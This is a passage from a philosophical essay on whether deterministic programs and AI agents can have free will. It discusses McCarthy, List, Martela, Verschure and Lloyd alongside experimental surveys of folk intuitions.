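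The dispute is therefore about what "able" means. *Folk Intuitions and the Conditional Ability to Do Otherwise* describes agents' ability to act differently in a deterministic universe as conditional, because they could have done so only if the past and the laws had been different. Compatibilists think this ability can be enough for free will, at least together with other mental capacities, but incompatibilists disagree. The robot has a conditional ability to take corridor A, because it would have done so if the boxes had not been there. Premise 2 is plausible only if free will requires an ability to act differently in exactly the same state and with the same input. The next section discusses List's answer, that a program has alternatives when we describe it in terms of beliefs and goals.

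### Frankfurt's challenge to alternatives

Even if the machine version shows that the robot had no alternatives, this might not matter. Harry Frankfurt argued in a 1969 paper that a person can be morally responsible for an action she could not have avoided. In his example, Black wants Jones to do something and is able to force him, but will step in only if Jones is about to decide against it. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never steps in. Jones could not have avoided the action, but it seems wrong to excuse him, because Black had no influence on what happened.

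In a computer case with the same structure, a second program monitors a chess program's search and replaces the move if the search is about to settle on anything but a knight move. The chess program settles on a knight move by itself. No other kind of move could have been played, but that doesn't help explain why the program moved the knight.

Robert Kane and David Widerker object that Frankfurt's example faces a dilemma. Black needs some sign of what Jones is about to decide. If the sign guarantees the decision, the example assumes determinism, and an incompatibilist will deny that Jones is responsible. If it doesn't, Jones could still have decided otherwise. The chess case has the first problem. The monitoring program can predict the move perfectly by running a copy of the search, but only because the chess program had no alternative. An incompatibilist who thinks that having no alternative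 rules out free will therefore has no reason to change her mind.

The case may still persuade someone who thought that responsibility obviously requires alternatives. But it doesn't answer the sourcehood objection, since the chess program's search came from its programmers and inputs. It also concerns responsibility, which is a different subject from free will according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism*, so someone could accept Frankfurt's conclusion about blame and still think free will requires the ability to do otherwise.

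Daniel Dennett makes a similar point with the example of Martin Luther, who refused to renounce his criticism of the Catholic Church and supposedly said that he could do no other. People still regard his stand as free. List instead thinks Luther could have renounced his criticism, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do.

### A program that responds to reasons

*Responsibility and Control* (1998), by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, proposes an account of responsibility that doesn't require alternatives. On this account, people are responsible for an action when the process that actually leads to it, such as ordinary deliberation, is their own and responds to reasons. Through this process, they must recognise reasons in an understandable pattern, including some moral reasons. There must also be at least one possible situation in which they have sufficient reason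 to act differently and, through the same process, do so for that reason.

A deterministic system can respond to its circumstances, because the test is whether it acts differently when its inputs are different. Suppose a delivery robot is taking blood samples to a laboratory. If a nurse marks another delivery as urgent, the robot makes that delivery first, and if the lift breaks down, it takes the ramp. A floor-cleaning machine that starts at two every morning, even during a flood, doesn't respond to its circumstances in this way. Both machines are deterministic, so determinism cannot explain the difference between them. Determinism also makes the test easier, since engineers can restore the robot's earlier state, change one input, and see what it does.

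The robot is still far from meeting the whole standard. It may change its route because a lift is broken, but not because a family is grieving in the corridor. A robot controlled by a language model might respond if it were told about the family. Whether it would then be acting on a moral reason, or only reacting to a string of words, depends on whether its states are about anything.

Fischer and Ravizza also require people to see themselves as the source of their actions and as fair targets of praise and blame. They include this requirement partly to deal with cases of manipulation, which the section on trained systems covers. In *When Do Robots Have Free Will?*, Nahmias, Allen and Loveall point out that Fischer and Ravizza do not say whether an agent must be conscious of its own reasoning to meet the requirement.

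Fischer leaves open whether determinism removes the ability to do otherwise. He could therefore accept the machine version's conclusion, N(O), and still hold that a sufficiently sophisticated deterministic machine could be responsible.

### Steward on what it takes to act

In *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012), Helen Steward argues that if determinism were true, there would be no actions at all, free or unfree. On her view, to act is to settle something that was open until then. When a cat walks across a room, it settles at each moment where its body will go next. If the distant past and the laws of nature had already settled this, the cat would have nothing left to settle, and its movements would merely be events that happened in it.

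Steward's argument is about world determinism, but one can adapt it to machines in the same way as van Inwagen's. In an indeterministic world, the robot's next input may remain open until the last moment. Once the input arrives, the robot's state and the input settle its behavior, leaving nothing for the robot itself to settle. It would then be no more an agent than a falling stone. This conclusion is stronger than premise 2, because it denies that the robot does anything, freely or otherwise.

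A compatibilist can reply that settling a matter does not require it to be open in this sense. When the robot reaches a junction, its state and input entail that it will turn right, but it still has to compare the routes, and if the comparison had favoured the left, it would have gone left. On this view, the robot settles the matter by making the comparison. Steward would presumably answer that the state and input had already settled the result, so the comparison only carries it out.

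I find it hard to see what further fact could decide between these two uses of "settle". But Steward's view has a disadvantage that the compatibilist's does not. Some interpretations of quantum mechanics are deterministic, and if one of them is true, then on her view no cat has ever chased a mouse. Most people are more certain that cats chase mice than of any interpretation of quantum mechanics.

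### The same argument applied to people

The machine version has no premise about silicon, so one can substitute a person. Let R be the fact that Anna's brain works as it does, S its state at birth, and X everything that has reached it from outside since then. Anna chose neither her brain nor the situation she was born into. If her brain's state and input fix what she does next, then by the same argument she has no choice about that either.

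Brains contain noise, and nobody knows how often it affects a decision. Suppose that in a thousand exact replays of a moment, Anna would make the same decision 999 times. The argument would not strictly apply to her, because she could have decided otherwise. But someone who held that Anna is free and the robot is not would have to base the whole difference on the one replay in which she decided differently. If human decisions are close to deterministic, a defender of premise 2 has to accept that people have little or no free will, or explain why so small a chance matters so much.

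*Fisher's Argument*, from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, sets out an older argument that also connects machines with people. Margaret Boden and Aaron Sloman had suggested that artificial intelligence would help show how free action fits with scientific explanation. Fisher replied that if a machine could act freely, so could a human; that humans cannot act freely if determinism is true; and that determinism is true. It follows that no machine can act freely. Unlike the argument from a fixed program, this one depends on the whole world being deterministic.

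List uses the comparison to defend the possibility of free will in machines. He quotes Dennett's description of a human being as an assemblage of roughly a hundred trillion cells, each a mindless mechanism. If people made of such parts can have free will, then being made of simple mechanical parts is not enough to rule it out for a computer. This doesn't show that any computer has free will, since free will might require the parts to be organised in a way that no computer's are.

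### What people judge about determinism

Philosophers on both sides often claim that ordinary people agree with them. In *Freedom and Chance*, Carstensen (2021) tested this in two online experiments. Participants read about imaginary worlds and said whether free will was possible there. In the first experiment's deterministic world, a man named Louis decides to have French fries for lunch, and would make the same decision every time if someone turned back the clock. In other worlds, earlier events did not completely cause later ones, or everything was a matter of probabilities. Each participant read about two worlds, one of them deterministic.

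The first experiment had 158 participants and the second had 132 after exclusions. Carstensen checked whether they understood the descriptions. The table gives the share of participants who said free will was possible.

| World | First experiment, all answers | First experiment, after checks | Second experiment, all answers | Second experiment, after checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 32% | 42% | 40% | 34% |
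| Not deterministic | 89% | 89% | 87% | 89% |
| Probabilistic | 62% | 91% | 67% | 62% |

Carstensen concludes that the ordinary concept of free will is incompatibilist. He reached the same conclusion with Sellmaier, Taylor and Deroy in a 2025 article, *Dualists and physicalists agree, free will is incompatible with determinism*. The second experiment in the thesis compared dualists, who think the mind is not physical, with physicalists, who think everything is physical. Physicalists were at first less willing to allow free will in the deterministic world, but the difference disappeared after the checks.

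In the first experiment, the checks left only 50 of the 158 answers about the deterministic world. About half of the participants took determinism to mean that thoughts and desires have no effect on what people do, even though the description said otherwise. Others assumed that the man could still have decided differently. Of the 31 people who understood both descriptions they read, 20 gave incompatibilist answers and 7 gave compatibilist ones.

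The second experiment's check may also have removed some real compatibilists. It counted people as misunderstanding determinism if they said that a man named John could have decided differently after someone turned back the clock. A compatibilist who understands determinism might give that answer because they think John kept the ability to decide differently. Carstensen notes that the check for whether thoughts have effects may also have removed some real incompatibilists. *Freedom From What?* (2022) reports evidence that this misunderstanding explains little of the effect of determinism on judgements of freedom, at least in one group of participants.

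Results from other studies are less uniform. *Conditions for Free Will Across Cultures* (Hannikainen et al., 2019) surveyed 5,268 people in twenty countries. American, European and Middle Eastern participants were more likely to see free will in someone who was the ultimate source of an action, but this mattered less to Asian participants. People who scored higher on cognitive reflection, the tendency to think past a first answer, were more likely to consider free will incompatible with determinism. In *What does “free will” mean?* (2025), 197 Americans judged people whose behaviour had causes outside their control. Most saw free will when the cause was a genetic trait, brain function, a preference or advertising, but not when it was a drug that made the person comply. However, these causes only shaped the behaviour, whereas determinism requires that prior causes fully determine it.

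### What people judge about robots

None of those studies was about machines. Joshua Shepherd had earlier asked people about a humanoid robot, Sal, who finds a wallet and either steals or returns it. People tended to say Sal acted freely if they had read that the robots were conscious, and to deny it if they had read that the robots were not. Nahmias and colleagues followed this up with two studies of students at Georgia State University.

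The analysis of the first study included 324 students. Some read about robots that learn from experience, others about robots with all their knowledge programmed in advance, and a third group about humans who behaved in the same way. The students attributed less free will to the robots than to the humans, but whether the robots learned made no detectable difference.

The second study, with 278 students in the analysis, also varied whether the robots were conscious. Students rated conscious robots higher on free will, but the result was borderline (p = 0.05), and consciousness had no significant effect on ratings of moral responsibility. Learning again made no detectable difference. The effect of consciousness on free will ratings disappeared once the researchers controlled for how far students thought the robots could feel emotions, including guilt, pride and regret. Ratings of whether the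 robots could experience sounds or smells did not predict free will ratings in this analysis. The researchers measured students' beliefs about emotion but did not vary them separately, so the study cannot establish that those beliefs caused the judgements about free will.

Neither study varied determinism. A robot that learns can be just as deterministic as one that doesn't, and the students read nothing about whether the robots' states and inputs fixed their behaviour. The results therefore cannot show that consciousness matters more than determinism to people's judgements. The two factors may not be independent, since *Determinism and attributions of consciousness* (2020) reports that telling people an agent's behaviour has deterministic causes changes how willing they are to call the agent conscious.

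Judgements like these are evidence about what people mean by "free will". If the ordinary meaning allowed for determinism, premise 2 would be true only of some technical kind of freedom. These judgements are weaker evidence about what free will requires, especially when people contradict themselves. In a comment on The Experimental Philosophy Blog's *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?* (2025), Sam Murray wrote that he and two colleagues had found that participants tend to give inconsistent answers about determinism.

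*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* uses the findings of Nahmias and colleagues to argue that a system that cannot feel guilt or pride cannot be meaningfully responsible. The argument also needs the premise that people's judgements are correct, which no survey of those judgements can establish. A survey could test whether people accept premise 2, but it would have to describe two robots that behave alike in an indeterministic world, only one of which has its output fixed by its state and input, and ask which, if either, has free will.

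## Accounts on which a deterministic program can choose

A typical chess program lists the legal moves, scores each one, and plays the highest-scoring move. Its state and input fix that move, so by premise 2 the program has no free will. Some computer scientists and philosophers still think a deterministic system can make real choices. On one account, it chooses by comparing alternatives, as the chess program does. On another, its alternatives appear when we describe it in terms of beliefs and goals.

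### McCarthy's two-part mechanism

The simplest account is in *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (2005), by the computer scientist John McCarthy. On his account, a system has simple deterministic free will if it selects its actions using a mechanism with two parts. The first part works out which actions are available and what would happen after each. The second decides which result is preferable and carries out the action that leads to it.

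McCarthy's example is greedy John, who always prefers to be richer. If John takes action A1, he will have $2 million, and if he takes A2, he will have $1 million. A theory that contains only these two facts is nondeterministic, because it leaves open which action he takes. If the theory also includes the rule that John does whatever leads to the result he prefers, it follows that he takes A1. His decision is deterministic, but he reaches it by using a theory in which both actions are possible. McCarthy thinks this explains the feeling of free will, since people can notice the stage at which they have identified their options.

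Two programs that play identically can differ in this respect. The usual program for noughts and crosses compares moves, but the game has so few positions that a programmer could store the right move for each one in a table. The table program would make the same moves without comparing anything, so it would not have free will in this sense. Ken Thompson's programs for chess endgames with five or fewer pieces also look up their moves, so they do not have it either.

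McCarthy also excludes almost all animal behaviour. He thinks a frog that flicks its tongue at a fly is reacting to what it sees, without comparing the results of catching the fly and leaving it. A human blink is also a reaction, but a walker who weighs a shortcut through some bushes against the risk of a branch in the eye is exercising free will. Practice often replaces such comparisons with automatic reactions. This has the odd result that a pianist loses free will over her fingering as she improves, though she can still choose whether to play.

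To find out whether apes compare results, McCarthy proposed an experiment in which a lever pushes a prize off a shelf to the left or right. The prize bounces off six baffles, each set to deflect it one way or the other, and reaches either the ape or a rival. The baffles have 64 possible arrangements. If an ape trained on 32 of them could handle the other 32 without more trial and error, he would conclude that it was predicting the bounces. But an ape that had found a shortcut rule might also pass. Engineers can read a conventional chess program's code to see whether it compares alternatives, but a neural network's code is mostly arithmetic and does not show whether the network does.

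### What a machine can do but won't

An earlier paper by McCarthy (2000) defines what a machine "can" do when it is part of a larger deterministic system. McCarthy imagines cutting the wires that carry the machine's outputs and sending other signals through them from outside. The machine can bring about a result if some sequence of signals on those wires would produce it.

He illustrates this with three simple machines. Machine 2 is a counter that starts at 0. At each step it adds the number it receives from machine 1 and twice the number it receives from machine 3. Machine 1's rule makes it send a 2 first and a 1 at every later step, while machine 3 always sends 0. The counter therefore goes from 0 to 2, 3, 4 and so on, and never reads 1.

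If machine 1 had sent a 1 at the first step, the counter would have read 1. So machine 1 can make the counter read 1, but it won't. Machine 3 cannot, because machine 1 sends a 2, which takes the counter past 1 whatever machine 3 sends, and the counter never goes down. This difference between the two machines is real even though the whole system is deterministic.

McCarthy thinks a robot that decides by reasoning should use this sense of "can". While it is reasoning, it has not yet computed what it will do, so it has to regard itself as able to do anything that some sequence of its outputs would achieve.

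What a machine can do in this sense depends on its place in the system, not on what is inside it. This gives strange results for people. If we cut the connection at a man's joints, he can jump over a building, because some sequence of joint movements would take him over it. If we cut at the nerves that control his muscles, he can't, because his muscles are too weak. But he can ride a unicycle even if he has never learned to, since the right nerve signals would keep him upright. Only a cut further in, at an imaginary organ that makes decisions, gives the ordinary result that he cannot dial a secret telephone number he doesn't know.

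We could keep holding more fixed until people can do only what they actually do, but McCarthy considers that sense of "can" superfluous. The machine version of the consequence argument requires a sense very close to it, because the argument holds the machine's functions, starting state and inputs all fixed. McCarthy's examples make a good case that we hold less fixed when we use "can" in everyday speech. But an incompatibilist can agree with this and still think free will requires the stricter ability.

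The definition is also very broad. Under it, a thermostat can leave a cold room unheated, because a different signal on its output wire would keep the heating off. McCarthy attributes a little free will to a chess program and none to a car, because the chess program considers alternatives.

### List's three conditions

List requires more than a comparison of results. On his account, a system has free will if and only if it meets three conditions:

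1. *Intentional agency*: it can act towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
2. *Alternative possibilities*: there are different courses of action that it could take.
3. *Causal control*: its beliefs, desires and intentions are the difference-making causes of what it does.

A competent adult who signs a contract normally meets all three conditions, and a sleepwalker who knocks over a vase does not. The conditions do not include consciousness, which List treats as a separate matter. They apply to the whole system that the hardware and software implement, so a phone would not acquire free will by running a suitable app.

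List judges whether a system meets the conditions by whether we need them to explain what it does. *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will* gives the example of two taxi drivers, one who takes List to Victoria Station and another who takes him to King's Cross the next day. A description of every neuron and engine part would hardly reveal what the two trips have in common, but we can easily explain them by saying that each driver understood where List wanted to go and intended to take him there.

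Dennett sometimes defines an agent as anything whose behaviour we can usefully predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it. List treats the need to explain behaviour this way only as evidence of agency, just as the success of theories of gravity is evidence that gravity exists. He argues that anything that meets the first condition, agency, also meets the second, having alternatives. When we explain why someone voted for one party, we assume that she had several to choose from and picked one by evaluating them against her goals.

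For the third condition, a mental state is a difference-making cause of an action if two counterfactual statements are true:

1. If the agent did not have that state, it would not perform the action.
2. If the agent had that state in other, similar circumstances, it would also perform the action.

The delivery robot's stored plan to use corridor B passes both tests. Without the plan, the robot would have used corridor A. With the plan and a slightly different battery level, it would still have used corridor B. The exact content of the robot's whole memory fails the first test. If one bit of the battery reading had been different, the memory would not have had that exact content, but the robot would still have used corridor B.

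A critic can reply that the few bits that store the plan also pass both tests, so the cause may still be at the level of bits. List argues generally against identifying mental states with lower-level ones. If a system has infinitely many possible physical states, almost none of the sets of those states can be defined by a finite expression, so we should not expect a belief to match a definable set. But a computer with a finite memory has only finitely many arrangements of bits, and any set of them has a finite definition, even if it is too long to write down. For computers, the argument must therefore depend on which description explains more.

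### Open choices from fixed steps

List accepts that free will requires alternative possibilities and that a program's bits and input allow only one next step. He reconciles these claims by distinguishing between levels of description.

Suppose two microstates, a1 and a2, both realise the macrostate A, much as different arrangements of molecules can have the same temperature. A fixed rule takes a1 to a microstate that realises B, and a2 to one that realises C. Each microstate has only one possible successor, but A can lead to either B or C. List uses a larger model of the same kind, with six moments and up to three microstates for each macrostate.

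In the delivery robot, A could be the state of wanting to reach the laboratory and believing that both corridors are clear and equally long. The program breaks ties with a step counter, turning left if the count is even and right if it is odd. The robot's beliefs and goal do not include the count, so they are compatible with either turn, but its bits do include the count and determine which way it turns.

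The reverse can happen too. If a microstate can lead by chance to either of two others, and both of those realise the same macrostate, then chance at the lower level disappears at the higher one. This is how logic gates work, because many slightly different voltages all count as a 1. A computer may therefore change from indeterministic to deterministic and back as we move up through the levels:

| Level of description | What a state consists of | Whether the state fixes what follows |
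|---|---|---|
| Physics | Voltages, temperatures, positions of electrons | Perhaps not, if nature is chancy |
| Logic | Stored bits | Yes, together with the input, if the machine works properly |
| Agency | Beliefs, goals, intentions | Perhaps not, if different bits can realise the same beliefs and goals |

Premise 1 concerns only the level of logic. List holds that free will requires alternatives at the level of agency, so he can accept premise 1 and reject premise 2.

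### Whether the openness is only ignorance

The robot's choice between corridors may seem open only because the description of A omits the step counter. Anyone who knew the count would know which way the robot would turn. Gebharter (2020), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon?*, makes this objection precise with a small model. A physical system can be in any of three states, and it stays in the one it starts in. An agent's state, either 0 or 1, depends on the physical state at each of three times.

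| Physical state | Probability | Agent's state at the three times |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1, 1, 1 |

If the agent is in state 1 at the second time, its next state is 0 with probability 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.5) = 0.375 and 1 with probability 0.625, so it seems to have two possible futures. But in a deterministic world, the system is actually in one of the three physical states. Once we give that state probability 1 and the others 0, only one row of the table remains, and the agent has only one future. Gebharter concludes that the model can explain why an agent who doesn't know its own physical state feels free, but not how the agent could be free.

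List considers this the most common objection to his view. He replies that indeterminism at the level of agency means that the agent's macrostate does not determine what it does next. This is consistent with the microstate determining it, because the definition doesn't mention microstates. He also thinks that possibilities should be treated as real if scientists need them for their explanations. People consider unemployment real, for example, even though it does not appear in quantum mechanics. He and Marcus Pivato also showed that an endless series of levels could coherently alternate between determinism and indeterminism. Such a world would have no bottom level to settle whether it was really deterministic.

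The last reply is little help to a computer, because premise 2 requires only some level at which the state and input fix the output, and the level of logic is one. The other replies show that the openness is more than a gap in somebody's knowledge, because the robot's beliefs and goal don't settle which corridor it takes, and reading the counter would not change that. But Gebharter asks whether this robot, in its actual state, could take either corridor. As in the dispute over the consequence argument, the two sides hold different things fixed when they talk about what an agent can do.

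Several other philosophers doubt that the distinction between levels resolves the dispute over whether free will is compatible with determinism. The distinction was supposed to satisfy incompatibilists, who think free will requires the ability to act differently with the past and the laws unchanged. Elzein and Pernu (2017), in *Supervenient freedom and the free will deadlock*, argue that it faces serious problems and leaves compatibilists and incompatibilists deadlocked. Galeazzi and Rendsvig, in *On the Foundations of the Problem of Free Will*, accept that the two-level model is formally consistent but think it falls short philosophically. *No Easy Compatibilism* also judges it unsuccessful.

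List calls his position "compatibilist libertarianism". Sekatskaya and Gebharter (2024), in *Supervenient fixity and agential possibilities*, argue that it is consistent only as a form of ordinary compatibilism, though they think it can then avoid the recent objections. Even if they are right, List's position could still challenge premise 2, as any form of compatibilism can.

McCarthy's account of openness is closer to the critics' view. A Martian with superhuman abilities could work out a chess program's next move from its electronics, while a human player may be able to rule out the disastrous moves but not tell which of two others it will make. He calls the player's picture of the program a nondeterministic approximation. This is consistent with his view that the program has free will, because he does not require the program's move to be open.

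### Options that an agent has reason to reject

Even if the openness is real, the robot's tie-breaking rule makes it look unimportant, because when the corridors are equally good, the robot picks one using a meaningless bit in its step counter. List agrees that randomness is not enough for free will, but he distinguishes it from having options, which he considers a different kind of indeterminism. On his view, an agent with two options can still choose one because she endorses it, and then her choice is not a matter of luck.

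Suppose the robot believes that corridor A is full of boxes, and so has a reason to prefer corridor B. Then perhaps every arrangement of bits that realises its beliefs and goal leads it into corridor B. If so, the robot is deterministic at the level of agency too, and List accepts that determinism at that level would rule out free will.

He could reply that corridor A is still an option. Theories of decision distinguish between what an agent could choose and what it will choose, and he thinks an agent could choose even options it has good reason to reject. But then the alternatives come from the theory's list of options, and the example with A, B and C does not establish them. This makes the robot's alternatives resemble those of greedy John, whose theory also contains an action he is certain not to take.

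The philosopher Gideon Rosen asked whether theories of decision need real options or only options that the agent imagines. In reply, List said that economists have a separate term, "consideration set", for the options to which an agent pays attention, which suggests that they regard the full set of options as real. This is stronger evidence about how economists speak than about what a deterministic machine can do, because an economist can use a set of options to predict a choice without taking a position on whether the other options were possible.

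### The chess program and the thermostat

McCarthy and List disagree about the chess program. McCarthy gives it a minimal kind of free will because it compares moves. He says people have more because they compare the consequences of moves in detail, while a typical program scores moves one at a time and keeps only the scores. Human players also think about the whole set of available moves, for example when they notice that a position is cramped. His test seems to exclude a thermostat, which turns the heating on or off in direct response to the temperature.

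List denies free will to both the thermostat and the chess computer. He thinks a mechanical explanation of the thermostat works just as well as saying that it believes the room is too cold and chooses to heat it, and is simpler. He thinks the same is true of the chess computer, which one can describe as a rule that takes each position to the next, with no mention of choices or goals.

The chess case is less clear than the thermostat case. No one could write out such a rule for every position, so in practice the rule would be that the program plays the move with the highest score. List acknowledges in a footnote that a rule that relies on the program's scoring function may not eliminate choice. He also allows that a system could have free will if it were too complex to explain in practice without attributing beliefs and goals to it. A strong chess program may already be close to that point,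 but he gives no measure of how complex a system must be.

The two methods can also differ on what would change the verdict. For McCarthy, replacing the program's search with a table removes its free will, even if it plays exactly the same moves. A simpler explanation of the program's behavior could remove List's grounds for attributing free will to it, even if the machine had not changed. He would then say that the earlier attribution had been a mistake, because he treats explanatory need as evidence of free will and not as its definition.

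*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, a critique from Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, argues that List's conditions describe only *functional autonomy*, the ability to pursue fixed goals flexibly without a human in control at each moment. On its account, strong free will also requires the ability to revise one's ultimate goals in light of values, which requires consciousness and emotions. Moral responsibility, a further level, also requires sensitivity to norms and reasons. The critique places all current AI at the level of functional autonomy and warns that calling such systems free would let developers avoid blame by saying that the system decided.

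Part of this critique does not apply to List, because he treats moral responsibility as a further capacity that free will alone does not provide. Its claim that he rejects emergence also conflicts with his description of free will as an emergent phenomenon. Its point about goals is stronger, because none of the three conditions concerns where a system's goals came from, and a developer may have installed them. But adding the ability to revise goals would not satisfy a defender of premise 2, since a deterministic system's state and input would also determine each revision.

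### Martela on two language-model agents

List offers a framework but does not claim that any existing system has free will. Martela (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, claims that agents combining a language model with memory, planning and a way to carry out plans have *functional free will*. He means that we need to treat them as free in order to explain what they do, which leaves aside whether their physical processes are deterministic. List objects to the label because it suggests a lesser form of free will, while he thinks the only kind is the one that exists at the level of agency.

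According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, Martela examined two cases. One is Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft. It uses a language model to propose its next task, writes a program to carry out the task, and corrects the program when it fails. The other is Spitenik, a fictional killer drone with the cognitive abilities of present-day unmanned aircraft.

He concluded that both cases meet the conditions of goal-directed agency, genuine alternatives and control over actions. In his view, we have to assume that such agents have free will if we want to understand and predict them. The Debrief reports that he looked at only these two systems, but he expects the approach to apply broadly to current agents built on language models.

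Voyager is the best example in support of this conclusion. If it mines iron and then makes a pickaxe, saying that it wanted a better tool is a far more useful explanation than listing the model's calculations. But the study cannot rule out another explanation that works as well. An engineer could explain much of Voyager's behaviour by its instructions, which set the overall aim of discovering as many different things as possible, and by the loop that requests a task, runs a program and returns the errors. Showing that the intentional explanation is necessary would require comparing how well it and the engineer's explanation predict what Voyager does in new situations.

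Spitenik provides even less evidence, because its behaviour is stipulated. It can show what the three conditions imply for such a drone, but not that any real drone meets them. Neither case can settle McCarthy's question about structure, because an agent could appear to weigh alternatives while only following a stored pattern.

Martela does not think free will is enough for moral responsibility. Aalto University quotes him as calling it one step closer, and he warns that responsibility may move from developers to the agents.

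### Verschure's test of stated reasons

A language model can give persuasive reasons for a choice even if those reasons had nothing to do with how it made the choice. Paul Verschure, a neuroscientist at Miguel Hernández University of Elche, has proposed a way to check. He does so as part of a theory of what he calls responsible autonomy, which he published in two 2026 papers in *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society B*. The Brighter Side of News' *Free will is not an illusion* explains its six capacities with the example of someone who finds a wallet on the way to work:

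| Capacity | In the wallet example |
|---|---|
| Active decoupling | Picturing the absent owner discovering the loss |
| Endogenous drive | Having needs of one's own, such as getting to work on time |
| Leeway | Considering whether to look for identification, take the wallet to a shop, or leave it |
| Normative self-governance | Applying a rule about respecting other people's property |
| Diachronic integrity | Acting in line with commitments that last over time |
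| Experiential ownership | Having a sense of starting and controlling the action |

People can exercise each capacity to a greater or lesser degree, so Verschure thinks researchers could also study freedom as a matter of degree. For example, a person in a hurry may consider fewer options but still keep a long-standing commitment. Leeway requires that several actions be available for consideration. If that means only that a system can represent and compare them, a deterministic program could have leeway in much the way McCarthy described.

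Verschure's proposed tests, the Evaluation Suite for Responsible Autonomy, are meant to examine how an AI system reaches its answers, whereas many benchmarks score only the answers. A system that always follows a rule may weigh it against other priorities, or a filter may block any output that breaks it, and the behaviour can be the same in both cases. To distinguish them, researchers would look for the process that is supposed to apply the rule, change it, and check whether the decision changes as they predicted.

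The same method can test a stated reason. If the delivery robot reports that it took corridor B because corridor A was crowded, engineers could restore its earlier state, remove only the information about the crowd, and run it again. If the robot still takes corridor B, the crowd probably did not make the difference. This test is close to the first of List's two counterfactuals.

The result could still mislead the engineers. If corridor A was also longer, either fact might have been enough on its own, and removing one would then have no effect even though the robot had used both. An intervention in a neural network may also unintentionally disturb learning, attention or other processes. Researchers limited to a system's public interface can vary their questions but cannot alter its internal processes. In that case, the proposal allows them to leave a capacity undetermined.

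The Brighter Side of News describes the papers as a theory and a plan for testing it, with much of the experimental work still to be done. Experiential ownership will probably be the hardest capacity to test in a machine. An experiment might show that a system's report of being in control depends on a process that controls its actions, but the system could have that process without having any experience.

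## Deterministic programs whose outputs cannot be predicted

A program's output may be impossible to predict even if the program's state and input determine it. List reports that several writers on AI have connected free will with this kind of unpredictability, but rejects the connection. If these writers are right, a deterministic program might be free because neither people nor the program itself can predict what it will do.

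### Deterministic, predictable and random

A system is predictable if someone can work out what it will do before it does it. Predictability depends on what that person knows and how fast they can calculate, whereas determinism depends only on the system. A system is random, as the term is used here, if its state and input allow more than one outcome and which one occurs is a matter of chance.

Determinism and predictability are different properties of a system. The next output of a seeded random number generator is fixed, but someone who doesn't know the seed cannot predict it. Even if each toss of a fair coin is truly random, the number of heads in a million tosses will be between 498,500 and 501,500 about 99.7% of the time.

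Unlike the generator, some programs are hard to predict even when no information is missing. Suppose a program checks whether each even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes, and stops if it finds one that isn't. Each step is simple arithmetic with only one possible result. But the program will stop only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and mathematicians have been trying to settle that since 1742.

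Premise 2 has no condition about predictability, so it applies to the Goldbach program too. Anyone who uses unpredictability to argue against the premise therefore has to explain why unpredictability matters to freedom.

### Lloyd's contrary decider

In *A Turing test for free will*, Lloyd (2013) argues that people feel free because they cannot foresee their own decisions, and that they would feel free even in a deterministic world. He defines a *decider* as anything that takes in a problem, processes it and gives a decision. For simplicity, he considers only yes-or-no questions. He assumes that a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, could simulate how any decider reaches its decisions, whether it is a program, a dog or a person.

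Suppose someone wrote a perfect predictor. For any decider and any question, it would report the decider's answer, or report that the decider will never reach one. If we number all the deciders and all the questions, we can put the predictions in a table, which might begin like this:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Decider 2 | No | No | Yes |
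| Decider 3 | Yes | Yes | Never answers |

A programmer could then use the predictor to build a contrary decider. Given question k, this decider predicts what decider k will answer to that question. It answers no if the prediction is yes, and yes if the prediction is no or "never answers". In this table, it would answer no, yes and yes. It therefore disagrees with decider 1 about question 1, decider 2 about question 2, and so on through the list.

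But the contrary decider is itself a program, so it must be on the list, say at number 5,000. When it receives question 5,000, it looks up the prediction of its own answer and gives a different one. The prediction is wrong, so a perfect predictor cannot exist. Turing used the same kind of argument to show that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

The proof rules out only a prediction method that works for every decider. A program that answers yes to everything is easy to predict, and a particular person might be too. Lloyd accepts this, and adds that there is no general way to tell in advance which decisions are predictable.

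Real agents also have limited time. Lloyd's example is a dog that has to fight if it hasn't decided to flee by a certain point. If we count no answer after T steps as a no, a perfect predictor is possible, because it can simulate the decider for T steps. But the predictor cannot always finish within T steps. If it could, so could the contrary decider, and the same contradiction would follow. Lloyd takes this part of the argument from a 1965 theorem by Hartmanis and Stearns.

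Lloyd applies both results to deciders that can simulate themselves, and concludes that it is less efficient to simulate yourself than to be yourself. His summary states this without exceptions, but his argument shows only that a general method must take longer than the decider for some decisions. The argument also measures time in steps, so a faster computer could still finish first. A computer a thousand times as fast as a brain could take a hundred times as many steps and finish in a tenth of the time. Lloyd imagines a computer that simulates someone's brain and announces her decision before she reaches it, which he thinks she would find demoralising.

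### Four questions for a machine to ask itself

Lloyd proposes a test that a system gives itself:

1. Am I a decider?
2. Do I make my decisions by a process that a computer could in principle simulate?
3. Can I model and simulate, at least partially, my own behaviour and that of other deciders?
4. Can I predict my own decisions beforehand?

A system that honestly answers yes to the first three questions and no to the fourth is likely to believe that it has free will. Lloyd thinks a system that answers yes to all four is lying. A thermostat fails the test because it has only two internal states and cannot model itself. Lloyd thinks a phone's operating system seems to meet all the criteria, because it decides which apps run, assigns memory to itself and to them, and could simulate any other computer if someone kept adding memory. He doesn't claim that it is conscious.

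The test assesses whether a system will believe it has free will, and that belief could be false. Lloyd says compatibilists can see his results as justifying a central feature of free will, while incompatibilists can see them as explaining an illusion. He therefore gives neither side a reason to change its mind about premise 2.

One of Lloyd's own examples also casts doubt on the explanation. For years, he and his wife had lunch at the same restaurant. He would study the menu for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, and then order the same half plate of chile rellenos. His wife always knew what he would have. Lloyd could also have predicted his order with a very simple rule, yet the choice felt open to him.

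### The Conscious Turing Machine

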